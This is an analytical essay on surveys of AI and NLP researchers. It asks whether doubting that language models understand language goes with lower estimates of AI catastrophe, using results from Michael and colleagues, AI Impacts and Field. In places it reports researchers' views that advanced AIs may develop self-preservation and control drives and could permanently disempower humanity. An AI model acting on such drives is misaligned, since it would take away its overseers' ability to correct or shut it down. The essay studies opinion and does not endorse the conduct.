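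Respondents who left a box unmarked also did not necessarily think that current systems had that trait. Only 53% marked "embodiment", meaning a physical presence in the world, as something current systems lack, although nearly all of the other 47% presumably knew that ChatGPT has no body. They may have skipped the box because embodiment had nothing to do with their idea of intelligence, or because they were hurrying. If people who thought understanding was missing skipped its box equally often, the 36% who marked it would represent about 68% who thought so. That correction is probably too large, because 57% of respondents considered understanding relevant to intelligence, compared with 23% for embodiment, and so more of them had a reason to pay attention to it. The real share of doubters could be anywhere between 36% and about two thirds. That range includes the even split of 2022, as well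 as large majorities for and against understanding.

Højer and colleagues defined planning as anticipating events and organising actions by a deliberate strategy. It was among the abilities that respondents most often marked as missing, at 58%, so at least 22% of respondents must have marked planning as missing without marking understanding as missing. The five-step argument for a low risk estimate depends on whether AI can plan, and a survey that asked only about understanding would have counted these people as believers and missed their doubts about planning. Neither Højer and colleagues nor Fierro and colleagues asked about catastrophe, so their surveys cannot show whether people with such doubts give lower risk estimates.

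### Does the 2022 split describe the field in 2026?

The 51% figure is too old to cite as current. Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers before ChatGPT's release. In the version published in 2023, they suggested that views might have changed since the survey, and pointed to GPT-4, which some researchers had described as a step towards AGI. Højer and colleagues surveyed researchers two years after ChatGPT's release, but they asked a different question, and those answers are now almost two years old.

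Researchers have continued to disagree in print. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald wrote an article that was optimistic about what linguists can learn from language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, who responded with *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls the "stochastic parrots" label "an insult to people's intelligence". According to the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026), *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a special issue of replies that summer, in which several Maryland linguists criticised Futrell and Mahowald's optimism. These exchanges are mostly about whether the models can help explain human language, rather than whether they understand it. They also come from people with strong enough opinions to write an article, so they are weak evidence of how the rest of the field would divide.

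Researchers still seem divided over whether language models understand language, with a substantial group on each side.

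## Understanding and catastrophe in the 2022 survey of language researchers

The 327 researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a text-only model could understand language, and they also answered a question about catastrophe. Few surveys put both kinds of question to the same people, so the correlation between the answers would be unusually direct evidence on whether people who doubt that models understand language worry less about catastrophe. Michael and colleagues calculated the correlation but did not publish it, though their other results limit how large it can be.

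### The catastrophe item

The survey asked whether it is "plausible" that "decisions" by AI or machine learning systems could lead, before the century ends, to a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war or worse. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. On average, respondents guessed that this share would be 37%. Uninformed guessing would tend to give 50%, so researchers seem to have known that this was a minority view with a sizeable following.

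The item drew a lot of criticism in the comment boxes. Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI, which is probably right. But researchers who expect only smaller disasters were correct to disagree with the statement, so the objection gives no reason to think that more than 36% expected a disaster on the scale of nuclear war.

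Other respondents objected to the word "decisions", commenting that AI systems have no agency and that every so-called decision goes back to the people who chose the training data, the design, the tests and where the system would run. Someone with this objection could reject the statement while thinking a disaster involving AI quite likely. Researchers who doubt that models understand anything seem more likely than others to raise it. If they did, the survey would understate their worry and overstate the correlation between believing that models understand and being concerned about catastrophe.

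Respondents also imagined very different disasters. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Michael and colleagues report that some called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would give it the "big red button". Others thought that an AI system used as a minor indicator could make a catastrophic mistake if countries were already close to war. Some had in mind brittle systems that fail when conditions differ from their training data and set off a weapons launch. This last scenario doesn't require a system that understands anything, and poor understanding makes it more likely. Two researchers who both think language models understand nothing could therefore give opposite answers, one because they trust generals to keep AI away from launch decisions and the other because they expect generals to rely on it for warnings.

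Many respondents may have taken "plausible" to mean little more than possible. About 23% agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that future NLP research would have a positive impact on the world. Some of them may expect benefits large enough to outweigh a substantial chance of something like nuclear war, but it seems more likely that most thought the chance was small.

### What goes with belief in understanding

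To calculate correlations, Michael and colleagues ordered the possible answers to each statement as disagree, weakly disagree, any refusal to take a side, weakly agree, and agree. Placing refusals in the middle is questionable, since a person who calls a question ill-posed is not halfway between yes and no. But the team reports that leaving out the refusals gave nearly identical results.

Respondents who agreed that a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to hold several other opinions. In the table below, the correlations and the overall agreement are survey results. The last two columns illustrate each correlation by treating every answer as a yes or no and giving the percentages that would produce it.

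| Statement | Rank correlation with belief in understanding | Overall agreement | Agreement among crediters (illustration) | Agreement among doubters (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | +0.42 | 57% | 77% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | +0.30 | 17% | 28% | 6% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | −0.30 | 82% | 71% | 94% |
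| The field focuses too much on scaling up | −0.35 | 72% | 57% | 88% |
| Representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | −0.38 | 50% | 31% | 69% |

Michael and colleagues describe two camps, "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist". The optimists think that making models bigger could solve most problems in NLP and might lead to AGI. The pessimists think that the field has overdone scaling and should learn more from linguistics and cognitive science. The camps are loose, since in the illustration more than a third of the doubters still see recent work as a step towards AGI, and nearly three quarters of the crediters reject the strong claim about scaling. In the peer-reviewed version, they call all their correlations "weak to moderate" and warn against sorting individuals into the two groups.

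This optimism is about what models will be able to do, and an optimist can still be very worried about the result. The link with AGI matters most for estimates of risk, because it is close to the five-step argument's assumption that people who deny that models understand also tend to expect less from them. The link and the assumption differ slightly because the AGI item covers reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as well as language modelling. A researcher could think that text teaches a model nothing about meaning and still have been impressed by a program that learned to play games.

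### The missing correlation

Michael and colleagues discuss at some length which other beliefs go with crediting models with understanding, but they don't mention catastrophe there. They also print a table of the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, out of 417 such pairs among 32 statements in six parts. The statements on understanding and catastrophe were in different parts, but their correlation is not in the table. The weakest correlation listed is 0.28, so theirs must lie between about −0.28 and +0.28.

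The table appears to contain a misprint. One row gives a correlation of +0.38 between thinking that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value and thinking that a model trained on images and other data as well as text could understand language. It is hard to see why researchers who hold the first view would be more likely to hold the second. The table also lacks a correlation one would expect to find, between the item on progress towards AGI and the item on understanding by the same kind of model. Most likely, someone typed the number of the wrong statement. The peer-reviewed version repeats the row and contains another numbering error, where Michael and colleagues discuss the catastrophe item but cite the number of the item on economic upheaval. But all five correlations that the table lists for text-only understanding match those in the text of the 2022 report, so the apparent misprint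 gives little reason to doubt the limit of 0.28.

To see what that limit allows, treat each answer as a yes or a no. Let *a* be the share of crediters who call a catastrophe plausible and *b* the share of doubters who do. Let *u* be the share of all respondents who credit a text-only model with possible understanding (0.51) and *c* the share who call a catastrophe plausible (0.36). For two yes/no answers, the correlation is:

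φ = (a − b) × √(u(1 − u)) / √(c(1 − c))

The first square root is 0.50 and the second is 0.48, so a correlation of 0.28 implies a gap between *a* and *b* of 0.28 × 0.48 / 0.50, or about 27 percentage points. The two groups together must average 36%, which puts the crediters at 49% and the doubters at 22%. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way. These percentages illustrate what is possible within the survey's limit, since nobody has published the real ones.

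| Correlation between understanding and catastrophe | Crediters who call a catastrophe plausible | Doubters who call a catastrophe plausible |
|---|---|---|
| +0.28 (upper limit) | 49% | 22% |
| +0.11 (threshold for statistical significance) | 41% | 31% |
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| −0.11 (threshold for statistical significance) | 31% | 41% |
| −0.28 (lower limit) | 23% | 50% |

This conversion is only approximate because the published correlations come from answers with more than two levels, but it can be checked against results published as both correlations and percentages. For living in the United States and crediting models with understanding, the published correlation is +0.22, and the formula gives about 0.24 from the percentages. For belonging to an underrepresented minority and calling a catastrophe plausible, the published correlation is +0.19, and the formula gives 0.21. These errors are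 small enough to make the table a fair guide.

A gap of 27 points, the upper limit, would mean that respondents who credit models with understanding were more than twice as likely as those who doubt it to call a catastrophe plausible. That would be worth knowing, but it would hardly help anyone predict an individual's answer. Someone who knew nothing about a respondent could guess that they reject the catastrophe statement and be right 64% of the time. Learning that the respondent credits models with understanding would barely improve the guess, because about half of that group would still reject the statement.

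The limit also applies only to these 327 people. If their correlation were exactly 0.28, the true correlation for the field could be between about 0.18 and 0.38 from random sampling error alone. A moderately strong link among NLP researchers is therefore still possible, but only if the sample's correlation is right at the limit.

Beliefs other than those about understanding also had weak links to catastrophe. The catastrophe item does not appear in the table of 20 correlations, so it had no correlation stronger than about 0.28 with any of the 28 statements outside its own part of the questionnaire. Among respondents who agreed that NLP's future impact will be good, 32% called a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who disagreed. The correlation between these two items works out to only about −0.20 because just 13% of respondents expected a bad or neutral impact. By contrast,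 the item on text-only understanding appears in five of the table's 20 rows. The catastrophe item may correlate weakly with the others because respondents had different disasters in mind.

There is some reason to expect a small positive correlation between belief in understanding and belief in catastrophe. Belief in understanding has a correlation of 0.42 with belief in progress towards AGI. Michael and colleagues also report that all four statements in the part on AGI and major risks correlate positively with one another, but they don't give the size of the correlation between progress towards AGI and catastrophe. If it were 0.3, and if expectations about AGI were the only thing connecting understanding with catastrophe, the correlation between those two would be 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.13. That would be just large enough to be statistically significant in this survey. Any other connection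 between the two beliefs would change the result, and a fear of brittle systems among people who doubt that models understand would lower it, possibly below zero.

Michael and colleagues show the correlations for all pairs of statements as a chart of coloured squares without numbers, and the peer-reviewed version has the same kind of chart. They also set up a website for exploring the results. They promised respondents not to release individual answers publicly, so outsiders cannot download the data and calculate the exact correlation between views on understanding and catastrophe. But the consent form allows them to share anonymised data with other researchers, who could find the correlation with a few lines of code and check whether it differs between people who agreed weakly and people who agreed outright.

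### Evidence that points the other way

Some of the other results seem to show a negative link, with the people who think least of the models being the most worried. One comes from principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to vary together and combines each set into a single scale, called a component. Each answer has a loading, a number for how heavily it counts towards the scale and in which direction. Michael and colleagues ran the analysis on 101 variables, including survey answers and facts about the respondents such as gender and job, and gave the main components informal names.

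The component "Scaling Maximalism" explains the largest share of the variation among respondents, 11.7%. Belief that a text-only model could understand language has the highest loading on it (+0.36). The view that a catastrophe is plausible loads on a different component, "Deep Learning Pessimism" (+0.25), which explains 5.2% of the variation. Respondents who score high on this component also tend to think that research on explaining models and on interpreting them from the outside is on the wrong track (+0.33 and +0.32), that most NLP research is dubious science (+0.28), and that NLP's future impact is unlikely to be good.

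Respondents with a low opinion of the field do tend to worry more about catastrophe, but it is less clear whether those with a low opinion of the models do. The pessimism component is mostly about researchers and their methods, and a person can think that interpretability research has failed precisely because the models are powerful and nobody knows how they work. That person would credit the models with understanding and still worry about catastrophe. Doubt about understanding is not among the five largest loadings on this component, so its loading is no bigger than about 0.23 in either direction. The method also makes the components uncorrelated with each other, so a respondent's score on the scaling component does not help predict their score on the pessimism component. Doubt about understanding and worry about catastrophe could still be correlated, positively or negatively, through smaller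 loadings on many other components.

It is more surprising that catastrophe is not among the main loadings of a third component, which Michael and colleagues call "Concern about Fast Progress". This component combines the views that AGI should be a priority (+0.48) and that recent work is a step towards it (+0.38), so catastrophe should appear here if fear of it comes mainly from fear of AGI. The list omits loadings below about 0.24, so the loading for catastrophe must be smaller than that. However, none of these components explains much of the variation in the answers. It took 34 components to account for 80% of it, which suggests that researchers' opinions don't fall into a few neat groups.

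The differences by gender are a more direct hint of a negative link between believing that models can understand language and considering an AI catastrophe plausible. Women were less likely than men to agree that a text-only model could understand language (37% versus 58%), but more likely than respondents overall to call a catastrophe plausible (46% versus 36%).

The difference between women and everyone else contributes very little to the correlation between individuals' views on understanding and catastrophe, so the group averages don't show that individuals who doubt that models understand are more worried. That contribution is the product of two correlations. By the formula above, being a woman has a correlation of about −0.16 with crediting models with understanding and about +0.12 with calling a catastrophe plausible, which gives a product of about −0.02. The rest depends on how the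 two views correlate among women and among men separately, and Michael and colleagues do not publish that breakdown.

People who credit models with understanding could also easily be the more worried group. Suppose that 60% of the women who credit models with understanding call a catastrophe plausible, compared with 38% of the women who doubt that models understand, and that the figures for everyone else are 42% and 21%. These invented numbers match the published averages for women and for the whole sample, in which women have a lower opinion of models and worry more. The correlation across all respondents would be about +0.20, well within the survey's limit.

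The difference between groups may also have nothing to do with language models. Among respondents who identified as members of an underrepresented minority in NLP, 53% called a catastrophe plausible, the highest share the paper reports for any demographic group. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minority researchers may be pessimistic about people's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed these groups disproportionately. Someone could be pessimistic for this reason without having an opinion about whether a model understands English. The explanation is a guess, since the questionnaire had no questions about past harm or trust in institutions.

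The largest group difference on understanding was between regions. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Michael and colleagues mention no regional difference in their discussion of the catastrophe item, so the European doubters are not evidence of greater or lesser worry. Location could not have affected the overall correlation between the two items much. The correlation between living in the United States and answers on catastrophe is not among the ten strongest between demographic groups and answers, so its size is at most 0.19, the weakest of those ten. Multiplying that by 0.22, the correlation between living in the United States and answers on understanding, gives at most about 0.04 in either direction.

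## How AI researchers' probabilities of catastrophe are obtained

The 2022 survey asked language researchers only whether a catastrophe was plausible. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers for probabilities since 2016, and the press regularly reports its results. A probability should be easier to compare with a person's other beliefs than a yes or no, but the numbers depend on how AI Impacts words the question, and a few very high answers skew the averages upward.

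*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, for which the researchers tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. A trial had shown that more people reply when paid, so they offered everyone $50. Many invitees work on subjects other than language, such as robotics or the mathematics of learning, and may never have thought hard about whether a chatbot understands English.

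### Four questions about the worst outcome

Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups' answers larger than sampling error must come from the wording.

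| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The answers to the first two questions are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction from future AI advances, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the group asked about losing control gave a mean 3.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5.5 points. Naming a way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Either most respondents expect any such disaster within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

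Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the question. One passage of the paper incorrectly has "greater than 10%". If 51.4% of a group had answered above 10%, the group's median would also be above 10%, and no group's median was. Many people must have answered exactly 10%.

Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that there will one day be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. The mean was lower than on the extinction questions, although one would expect higher numbers here because respondents were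 assuming very powerful AI and extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome. The reason may be that respondents had to take every point they gave the worst outcome from the other four.

This assumption matters when looking for a link between doubts about understanding and low risk estimates. A researcher who considers language models a dead end may give a low probability of extinction because she expects no powerful AI for a long time. Under the fourth question's assumption, that reason no longer applies. If doubters worry less mainly because they think powerful AI is far off, the link should be much weaker in answers to the fourth question than in answers to the three extinction questions.

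Small probabilities are especially sensitive to how researchers ask for them. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction-level AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. Estimates were much lower when the researchers gave examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected, but some of them may still use "5%" to mean little more than "small, but not zero". If everyone inflated small chances in the same way, the percentages would be too high, but a rank correlation between views on understanding and risk estimates would not change.

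### Why averages mislead

On the general version of the extinction question, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of the 1,321 respondents gave very high probabilities. At least half answered 5% or less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) compared these answers with those of 241 language models and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

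A few people can create a difference between the means of two groups. Suppose 100 people think language models understand and 100 doubt it, and the two groups give identical sets of risk estimates. If five people in the first group changed their answers from 5% to 90%, that group's mean would rise by 4.25 percentage points. The first group would then expect more danger on average, although its other 95 members would be no more worried than the second group.

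The wide spread also makes real differences hard to detect. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 points. In a survey with 50 doubters and 50 crediters, about the size of Field's, the two groups' means would have to differ by roughly 9 points to be distinguishable from chance.

A few extreme answers have little effect on medians, but medians can hide differences between groups because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the fourth question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% among respondents in industry and in academia, among those who had studied in Asia, in North America and elsewhere, and among those who had thought more and less about the subject. These groups may still differ. Comparing the share of each group that gives at least 10%, or computing a rank correlation across individuals, is a better way to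 look for a link with views on language model understanding.

### The newer survey and other thresholds

The next AI Impacts survey shows that a median can move suddenly. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 (10%) replied. AI Impacts kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

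The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If about half of the respondents received that version, as in 2023, the 95% interval for the rise in the mean runs from about 0 to 4 points. When AI Impacts combined all three extinction questions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023 the share giving at least 10% was already between 41.2% and 51.4%. The median doubled even though worry about extinction did not, because a shift of a few points was enough to take that share past half and move the median to the next popular round number.

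The newer survey also had a lower response rate, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on. Its answers are the newest in this series, but they predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026, so they don't measure current opinion.

Other surveys define catastrophe so differently that their percentages are not comparable with these. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which the same experts answer questions over several rounds. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the risks included inequality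 and environmental harm. An expert could expect such a loss and still think extinction nearly impossible.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a threshold between these two. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for predictions and later checks their accuracy. According to a Greek report by Insider.gr on a *Bloomberg* article, the institute asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This question covers disasters that most people would survive, but it would exclude a future in which AI permanently took control of human affairs without killing many people, which AI Impacts counts as "disempowerment".

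Some people in 2026 repeated the claim that only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction. Its source is unclear, and it does not match AI Impacts' 2023 results, in which 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. A figure as low as 3% could come from a survey that asked researchers to name the one risk that worried them most. Grace and colleagues let 1,345 respondents rate their concern about each of 11 scenarios, and 86% had substantial or extreme concern about false information. If respondents could have picked only one risk, few might have chosen extinction, and even some who gave it a 10% chance might have picked something else. Without the wording of the original question, the 3% figure is not evidence of how probable researchers think extinction is.

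### Who replies

After the 2023 results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism from several researchers who had been invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. This is true of the fourth question, but the three extinction questions don't require that assumption, and someone who thinks powerful AI will never arrive can answer 0%.

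Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. The results partly support his objection, since respondents gave higher estimates for the one version of the question that named a cause.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out AI ethics conferences such as FAccT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at FAccT, so the invitation list may have missed some of the researchers who deny most firmly that language models understand anything. If those researchers also tend to give unusually high or low risk estimates, their absence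 would distort any correlation between views on understanding and estimates of risk.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts receives money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made reducing the danger from advanced AI one of its main causes. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on why AI might not drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume.

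AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the objection that people worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

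This is good evidence that people who already worried about AI did not produce the 5% median, but weaker evidence about people like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and left. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than 5%, the share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. That is close to the worst case, and it is unlikely because these people could see only the first three pages of questions, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Most of them probably left for some other reason, such as lack of time.

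People who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply to the survey and gave higher risk estimates, so a representative sample would have included slightly more people from this group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that surveys of this kind may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These researchers could give either high or low estimates of danger.

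One table in the 2023 paper probably contains an error. In it, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. Grace and colleagues probably swapped the 71% with another number in the same column, 41%, which fits both the medians and the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%. If so, the gap between the two groups is about 7 points rather than 37.

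### A room full of worried people

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked nearly the same extinction question of an audience that had chosen to hear about the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey both before and after the event.

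Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares had also changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and by offering seven ranges, only one of them below 5%. Both changes may have raised the answers. A second item allows a cleaner comparison because pollsters had used the same wording elsewhere. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed between those polls and the event, but a difference of about 53 points from students at the same university suggests that the audience was far from typical.

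After the event, the median had risen to the 60–80% range and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the audience did not change their answers, but 29 people raised theirs and 6 lowered them. The increase was concentrated among people who knew less about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 2 of the 10 self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

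The event had no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. People answered right after hearing him, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody asked them again weeks later. The results show that one evening can change people's written answers, at least temporarily.

During the discussion, Kestin asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting what people want. Kestin and Soares suggest that this argument may explain why the experts' estimates fell. If so, those experts became less worried because they credited the models with understanding. But the suggestion is based on the answers of two people, and the survey had no question about what language models understand.

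### The missing question about understanding

Grace and colleagues did not ask about understanding either. AI Impacts uses almost the same questions every time, so the 2024 survey probably omits it too. The closest they came in 2023 was asking about 650 respondents to rate, from very unlikely to very likely, whether some AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. One trait was being able to "talk like a human expert on most topics", and 81.4% thought it likely or very likely. Someone who thinks language models only mimic text without understanding it could easily agree, because good enough mimicry would sound like an expert.

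Respondents also judged to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of the 671 who received this question, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not specify the misunderstanding, so some of them may have been thinking of people who mistake fluent text for a mind.

The 2023 answers are public, and Kauk links to them. AI Impacts also lists a reanalysis of the survey with open-source code. The data cannot show whether views on understanding correlate with risk estimates, because the survey did not ask about understanding. If the public file keeps each person's answers together, anyone could compare people's risk estimates with their answers on whether AI will talk like an expert. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, about 310 people should have answered both that item and the general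 extinction question. Only about 60 of them would have doubted that AI will talk like an expert, so the comparison could detect only a large difference. Replacing the general extinction question with the fourth question would roughly double both numbers, but the fourth question tells people to assume that very powerful AI will exist.

A small poll in October 2026 came closer by asking about a different deflationary claim, that current methods will not lead to AGI. Playtech, a Romanian technology site, reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 63.7% found it very or somewhat plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Because the two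 shares add up to 116.1%, at least 16% of respondents must have held both views. Playtech does not report whether those who thought a breakthrough was necessary were less worried than the rest.

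## AI as a tool or as an agent: surveys that ask about both beliefs

The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers for probabilities of catastrophe but ask little about what they think AI is. Field's respondents rated both whether future AI will be a tool without goals or will develop drives of its own and whether catastrophic risks are overstated. He did not ask them whether language models understand, or for a probability of catastrophe.

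Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and people from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded his work. The fellowship group made up most of the AI safety researchers in the sample. He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were something else.

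Those percentages can't describe 111 people, because no whole number out of 111 gives 66.3%. They fit 86 people (57, 14, 8 and 7). The safety researchers' average answers in the table below are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were seven of them, and the other averages fit a total of 83. Field mentions that only 87 respondents got past a reading task midway through the survey, so he probably left out people who stopped early. His correlations may therefore come from fewer than the 111 people he cites.

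The nine statements came from Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with AI researchers. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to worrying about AI from 42 transcripts, then turned the nine most common into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
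|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
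| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

None of the statements is about understanding. If Claude's extraction was accurate, this is weak evidence that researchers who argued against AI risk in early 2022 rarely gave "it doesn't understand anything" as their reason. The closest statement is the one on existing paradigms, but Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A person could disagree with the statement because that standard is so high and still have a fairly high opinion of language models.

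### Which beliefs go together

Field charted the strongest correlations between the answers, drawing a line between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and its p-value was below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if the two beliefs were unrelated. With 111 people, a correlation of about 0.19 would pass the p-value test, so the 0.25 minimum is the stricter condition. Nine statements make 36 pairs, and if none of them were related, this rule would draw less than one line on average, so the network is unlikely to be due to chance.

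The perspective Field calls "AI as controllable tool" combines the beliefs that future AIs will have no goals, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective combines the beliefs that AIs will develop self-preservation drives and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The belief that some AIs may have welfare hardly correlated with anything else.

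People's wishes about AGI also fit the pattern. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who thought nobody should ever build it. Field calls these wishes "timelines", a word that other surveys use for predictions of when AGI will arrive. His finding that the tool perspective goes with shorter timelines therefore means that people with that perspective tended to want AGI sooner.

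Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, but his method groups statements, not people. If experts were instead spread along a single scale from unworried to worried, with most in the middle, the same statements would still correlate and produce the same chart. The averages look more like a single scale than two camps, since academics, the largest group, are close to the neutral 3 on most statements. Correlations of 0.25 are also weak. By the same rough conversion as for the 2022 NLP survey, knowing whether someone holds one belief would let you guess the other correctly about 62% of the time.

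The link between the tool view and low concern is also partly true by definition, because Field counts "risks are overstated" as one of the three tool beliefs. The informative finding is that people who deny that AI will have goals, or who trust that it can be switched off, are more likely to say the risks are overstated.

Safety researchers differ from academics much more on control than on goals. On average, they score only 0.36 points higher than academics on the emergence of self-preservation drives and 0.52 points lower on the tool statement. The gap on the off switch is 1.64 points. Many academics seem to accept that advanced AI may want to preserve itself but assume that people could stop it.

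### What "overstated" measures

The title of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is misleading, because Field didn't ask any respondents for a p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth under the threat of extinction, nonetheless describes his two camps as one "with a low p(doom)" and one "with a high p(doom)". This may well be true, but Field's data can't confirm it.

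His respondents' answers show why the step is risky. Of them, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These people apparently think others exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention. They would be hard to place in either camp, and the probability they assign to a catastrophe could be anything from a small fraction of 1% to 10% or more.

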